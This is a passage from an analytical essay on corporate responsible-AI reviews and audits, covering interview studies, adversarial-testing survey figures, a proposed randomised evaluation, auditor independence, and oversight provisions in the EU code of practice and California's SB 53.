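Reviews also work better when they fit engineers' existing routines. Madaio and colleagues organised their checklist by stage of development and looked for "pause points", moments when a team stops anyway. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners adapt such a checklist to their own products. Some ethics staff in the 2023 study had automated their tools so that teams would hardly notice the extra work. The automation gets more teams to use the tools, but a review that never inconveniences a team is unlikely to stop a launch.

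Outside pressure can achieve what internal advice cannot. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if a process is a roadblock with no obvious value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Employees sometimes got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product. Interviewees in the 2023 study agreed that laws with financial penalties would make executives take ethics more seriously, and hoped that legal standards would settle some of the arguments about thresholds. But they worried about crude rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect its users' demographic data.

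### Whether newer studies agree

The older interviews took place before companies were releasing generative AI at today's pace. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source to check them against. It reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

The view that responsible-AI work falls to lone volunteers now looks partly out of date. Studies published since 2023 describe more specialised jobs, routine fairness tests and compulsory checks before release. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. In one of the few studies that interviewed the same people twice, 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020 said in 2023 that AI ethics had become a more important issue.

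Nearly all the studies mention that companies support responsible-AI work less than they support building and releasing AI. This problem appears in recent studies as well as old ones, though a count across six years can't show whether it is as bad as it was in 2019. Fast releases add to the problem, because staff struggle to keep documents up to date when the model keeps changing. Generative AI also makes fairness harder to define, since a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers about almost anyone.

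Law seems better at creating procedures than at making them work. Deng and colleagues describe studies in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, where companies made fairness tests a formal requirement but rarely provided the experts to run them. In a more encouraging 2025 study, practitioners in Germany reported that legal duties and client demands had led to formal requirements for explaining what a model does.

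Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) studied generative AI in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 product managers in the US and surveying 303 people in product management roles, mostly in the US, Britain and Canada. About 77% of those surveyed said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like, and 37% said they lacked incentives. One interviewee who wanted a promotion said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", which is almost exactly what ethics owners had said in 2019.

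Ethics staff had earlier told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power, but product managers in the later interviews said that their bosses made the important ethical decisions. Some also assumed that another team had already approved the product. If executives assume that a product manager would have raised any serious problem, a product can go through several approvals without anyone examining it.

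In the survey, a quarter of respondents had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing. Both were more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI and where the company had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues describe a policy as making adversarial testing about 14 times more likely, but that overstates the result, because the figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of something with probability *p* are

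odds = p / (1 − p)

If 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial tests, their odds of testing are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%, for people at companies with a policy. They would therefore be about nine times as likely to test, not 14. The estimate is also rough, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing. The policy may not be the cause, since a company that cares about testing is also more likely to write a policy.

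The survey is weaker evidence about launch reviews at large technology companies than its subject suggests. Only a fifth of respondents worked in IT, and many may have been thinking of tools they used at work rather than products they sold. Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company helped find interviewees, although the researchers promised not to share the data with it.

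Smith and colleagues did not examine staff cuts. The earlier findings on reorganisations suggest that cuts like those at Twitter and Meta could weaken reviews more than the number of lost jobs implies, because departing reviewers take their contacts with them. The newer studies support the older account of why reviews fail. They also show that companies have more formal procedures than they used to, but not how well those procedures work when a major launch is at stake.

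### The limits of interviews

Interview studies are typically small. Deng and colleagues found an average of 27 participants, most of them in the US or Europe. Researchers often recruit through earlier participants, so much of a sample can come from one group of like-minded colleagues.

Confidentiality further narrows the range of people researchers can interview. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Critics who have left a company may speak more freely than satisfied employees, but the people with the worst stories may also have the most to lose by talking.

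Executives are largely missing from these interviews, although they usually make the final decision. The 2023 study includes an interview with a director at a big technology company who oversaw automated products. He said that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced, even though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. More interviews with executives could show whether they reject reviewers' advice or never receive it.

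Successful reviews are harder to study than failed ones. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so researchers hear more about public scandals than about prevented harms.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison between products that went through a review and similar products that didn't. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviewees can explain why a review frustrated them, but not whether it reduced harm. Comparing all reviewed products with all unreviewed ones would be misleading, because companies send their riskiest products to the strictest reviews. Those products could still cause more harm than the others, even if the reviews prevented much of it.

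### How to measure the effect of a review

A company that plans to introduce a stricter review could get a fair comparison by letting chance decide which teams start first. Half the product teams, chosen at random, would begin in January and the other half a year later. Products that could cause severe harm would get the full review in both groups. The study could work as follows:

1. The company registers every product when a team proposes it, so that the researchers can also count ideas the team later drops.
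2. In the first group, reviewers see the proposal early and can hold up the launch until a named executive answers their objections in writing. The second group keeps the existing process.
3. Outside testers, who don't know which group a product belongs to, check the released version for serious faults using tests fixed in advance.
4. For six months after release, the researchers record complaints and repairs. They also record delays and cancelled products, because a review that blocked everything would otherwise look perfect.

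The number of products needed in each group depends on how often serious faults occur. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of products with a serious fault under the old and new reviews. If the new review cut that share from 20% to 15%, the study would need about 900 products per group. Products from the same team tend to resemble one another, which makes each one less informative. With ten products per team and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by 45%, to about 1,300 per group. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in a year, so a company of that size could almost finish the study in twelve months. If the new review halved the share of faulty products to 10%, fewer than 300 per group would be enough.

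The study would have weaknesses. Engineers talk to each other, so some teams in the second group might copy the new checks. It would also miss rare disasters, since a failure that affects one product in 10,000 would probably not occur among 2,600.

It also would not work for flagship models, because a company releases only a few a year. For those, researchers would need dated copies of the reviewers' original findings, the version of those findings that reached executives, and the model before and after the review. They could then run the same tests on both versions of the model to see which reported faults the company had fixed before launch.

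## Whether auditors employed by the company can be independent

The records of an internal audit are only as reliable as the people who write them, and those people work for the company. Raji and colleagues concede in their paper on SMACTR that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". They want to keep audits from turning into reputation management, and ask auditors to be mindful of their own and the company's biases. This advice is sensible but doesn't protect an auditor from a manager who dislikes her findings.

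### What the company controls

A company can get reassuring results even from honest auditors, because it usually chooses the auditors, the scope of the audit, the standard they apply and what to publish.

Scope may matter most. Suppose 4 of a company's 40 products have a serious fault, and the auditors have time to examine 10. If they picked products at random, their chance of including at least one of the faulty ones would be

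1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

If the managers of those four products can postpone their audits until next year, the chance is zero, however well the auditors examine the other products. SMACTR does not prevent this because it does not cover the choice of which systems to audit.

Auditors who judge a product by the company's own principles can find that it violates them, but not that the principles are too weak. The company can also rewrite the principles, as Google did in 2025. It hires, pays and promotes the auditors, and it can dismiss them, as Twitter dismissed nearly all of its ethics team. It also decides which results outsiders see. Twitter published an unflattering audit, but a company could make itself look better by publishing only favorable ones.

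### The case for insiders

The usual defenses of internal auditors are good reasons to have them, but they don't make the auditors independent. Defenders say that insiders see more and can act earlier. Raji and colleagues add that employees can trace a fault to the way the company develops its products and recommend changes that would affect later products too.

A better reply to the objection is that internal audits produce documents that outsiders can use later. An external auditor who has the test data, the original findings and the mitigation plan doesn't have to trust the employees who wrote them. Something similar happened when Twitter released its cropping code and outsiders found preferences that the company's own auditors had not tested for. But the company normally decides whether to share these documents with outsiders.

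### The record in finance and aviation

Raji and colleagues also point to finance, aviation, chemicals, food and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have long helped control risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. Part of that link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

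Finance and aviation never relied on internal auditors alone, which weakens the comparison with AI companies. In finance, companies built more controls into their accounting systems after the Equity Funding scandal of the 1970s and a US law against foreign bribery. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then required more attention to financial reporting and fraud. A bank's internal auditor can therefore point to a law when she objects, and her managers know that a regulator or an outside auditor may check the same accounts. In aviation, a regulator can ground an aircraft, and the families of crash victims can sue. An AI reviewer who thinks a chatbot treats some users unfairly can often cite only a company principle.

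Even with this support, internal audits have a mixed record. Raji and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and critics who argue that governance based only on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. Before the accidents, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees approve parts of the aircraft's design on its behalf, so legal authority doesn't by itself make an employee independent. Finance and aviation are reasonable evidence that internal audits help when someone outside can punish the company for ignoring them. They are much weaker evidence about audits that a company sets up voluntarily and can abolish.

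### What professional auditors mean by independence

Professional internal auditors are employees too, so their profession defines independence mainly by their position in the company. The main conditions are:

- The chief auditor reports to the board of directors. Plante Moran (2024), an accounting and consulting firm, adds that if the chief auditor answers to an executive for administrative matters, the board should also talk to the auditor regularly without that executive.
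- The board approves the audit plan and the budget. Senior managers may contribute, but they may not put pressure on the chief auditor.
- Auditors can see the records and question the people they need for their work.
- The board approves the appointment and removal of the chief auditor, so an executive can't simply dismiss one who brings bad news.

Under the professional principles quoted by the Wisconsin Department of Employee Trust Funds (2024), a state agency, the board "establishes and protects" the auditors' independence.

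The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) also sets rules for individual auditors. They should not audit an activity for which they were recently responsible. They must disclose anything that impairs their objectivity or appears to, and a chief auditor must disclose such a problem to the board. The institute lists a pay plan among the documents that can show compliance. Checking pay plans would be useful at a technology company, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on launches has a reason to approve them.

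Under these conditions, the managers under review would no longer choose the auditors or the scope of the audit. The results would still not be public, since internal auditors report to the board. Directors are not neutral either, because they want the company to succeed and a founder with enough votes can replace them.

### Google's and Microsoft's reviewers on the three lines

Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published a full classification of their AI review bodies under the three lines model, so the table places each body according to its known duties.

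| Body | Closest position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google executives who decide on launches | First line | They accept the remaining risk |
| Google's central AI reviewers | Second line | They assess products and recommend safeguards |
| Google's AGI Futures Council | Outside the three lines | It mixes senior managers with Alphabet directors and only gives advice |
| Microsoft's "champions" | Near the first line | They work inside the product groups |
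| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and AI Red Team | Second line | They set requirements or test products, but belong to management |
| Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | The board | Its members are directors who oversee the programme |

None of these bodies is part of internal audit, the third line. Both companies probably have internal audit departments, but their public accounts of AI launches do not describe those departments checking the reviewers' work. Alphabet's board could have learned from such a check which version of the Bard evaluation the executives had read.

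SMACTR auditors would usually belong in the second line as well, even though their work is called an audit. Schuett does not count it as an internal audit function either.

### Schuett's case for an internal audit function

Schuett argues that companies developing the most advanced AI models need an internal audit function. Directors are responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. He proposes that a chief risk officer report the size of the risks to the board and that a chief auditor advise the board on how reliable that report is.

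Schuett thinks internal auditors could be especially useful in checking tests for dangerous capabilities. A company may not test for some abilities at all, or its laboratory tests may not predict how people will use the model. The researchers who run the tests have often built the model and want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss the results and question the staff's interpretation. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, although Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for them.

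His proposal has several limits:

- Audits can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor might have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix.
- Senior managers can influence auditors informally even when the reporting lines are correct. Schuett therefore wants external auditors too.
- Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and there is no established method for auditing these companies.

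When he revised the paper in 2024, Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. This seems to conflict with his earlier finding that the big technology companies all seemed to have one, since Google DeepMind is part of Google. He may have meant that none of these departments examined the risks of advanced AI. The 2024 finding is two years old and rests on public information. Without results from an AI developer, his argument relies on experience in other industries, including finance.

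Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, of surrounding systems such as access controls, and of governance, which includes who can stop a release and who can override that decision. They judge governance audits to be the cheapest, and expect their results to stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than attacks on models. Someone with little knowledge of machine learning could check whether a required review took place before a launch.

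Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days. If one company released models at that pace, an annual audit would cover about three releases, some of them many months old. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend auditing different risks at different intervals.

### Whether outsiders are more independent

Outside auditors don't rely on the company for promotion, but they may still rely on it for income. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue for third-party audits and warn that a company can compromise an auditor it selects or pays. Confidentiality agreements can also keep the findings from the public. Raji, the lead author, had co-written the SMACTR paper on internal audits two years earlier. The two papers are compatible because she and her colleagues had always presented internal audits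 as a complement to external ones.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital, in addition to those by hired contractors such as the "big four" accounting firms.

Lam and colleagues cite research on "opinion shopping" in financial auditing, in which a company that can choose its auditor looks for one who will not warn that it may go out of business. An AI company could similarly avoid critical evaluators. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital, so commercial interests may shape external audits too.

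*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), which draws on a survey and interviews with people in the field, recommends that the law require independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of key findings. It also recommends formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation. These rules would stop the company from choosing the standard and controlling publication, which a better internal reporting line cannot do.

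Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that third parties assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Such organisations could gain work or influence from more external audits, but they also know the practical problems well.

Gomez and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists. The specialists would get better access than most outsiders, and the company would share fewer secrets than if it outsourced the whole function. But the chief auditor who chooses them would still be on the company's payroll, so the arrangement works only if the board protects that person.

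### Assurance under the EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers only the most advanced models and "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can sign the code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, or show compliance by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, for instance by recalling a model, since 2 August 2026.

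Measure 8.1 of the code divides responsibilities much as the three lines model does. Executives in charge of research or products own the risks. Another executive, who must not also run those activities, supports and monitors them. Somebody else must assure the board, or a similar independent body, that the company's risk processes are adequate.

A company can meet this last requirement by appointing a chief audit executive or a suitable sub-committee, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent". The code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". This is close to Schuett's proposal, but a company can comply without setting up a conventional internal audit department.

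The rules on testing models are stricter. Independent external evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one that went through the process, or the company searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A consultancy that got most of its income from the company would probably not qualify.

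Before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report on how it decided to proceed and how any external evaluators influenced the decision. The company is not expressly required to include disagreement among its own reviewers in that report.

The code lists informing staff of their whistleblower rights every year and not retaliating against them only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The binding protection comes from a separate EU directive and national laws. The experts who led the drafting of the code saw limits in those laws and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

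### Frameworks and whistleblowers under SB 53

California's SB 53 applies most of its governance rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. As enacted in September 2025, it concerns "catastrophic" risks, in which one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover smaller-scale risks such as Bard's bad advice about scuba diving.

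A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and its approach to using third parties. The law doesn't require an internal audit function or an external audit. False statements about following the framework are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

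The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest companies, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

The whistleblower rules are more detailed than those in the EU code. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, a developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. The rules don't cover disclosures to journalists, so they would not cover an interview like the one Daniel Kokotajlo gave The New York Times.

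Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

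A reviewer who worked only on fairness would probably fall outside these special rules, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect her.

### When a company must obey a review

Most of these provisions require a company to have a process, and only some of them require it to act on the result.

| Provision | What the company must do | Must it act on the result? |
|---|---|---|
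| EU code, assurance to the board | Assign someone to report on whether its risk processes are adequate | This provision does not make the board follow the report |
| EU code, decision to proceed | Compare a model's risks with its own acceptance criteria | Yes, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| SB 53, safety framework | Publish and follow its own framework | Yes, but only as far as the framework requires |
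| SB 53, internal whistleblower channel | Investigate, give updates and inform the directors | It has no specific duty to stop a launch |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, including any exceptions in it. If the framework lets the chief executive approve a model against the reviewers' advice, the chief executive can do so legally. The company can also weaken the framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and it can act on the new version before the 30 days are up. The EU code limits such changes more strictly because a signatory's framework must remain "state-of-the-art", a standard the company doesn't set alone.

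The EU code bars a signatory from releasing a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. But the company still writes the acceptance criteria and decides whether the model meets them. An executive who can't overrule a negative finding has more reason to prevent one, by narrowing the tests or having someone soften the wording. Reviewers therefore need more protection under such a rule than in a company where executives can openly accept the risk.
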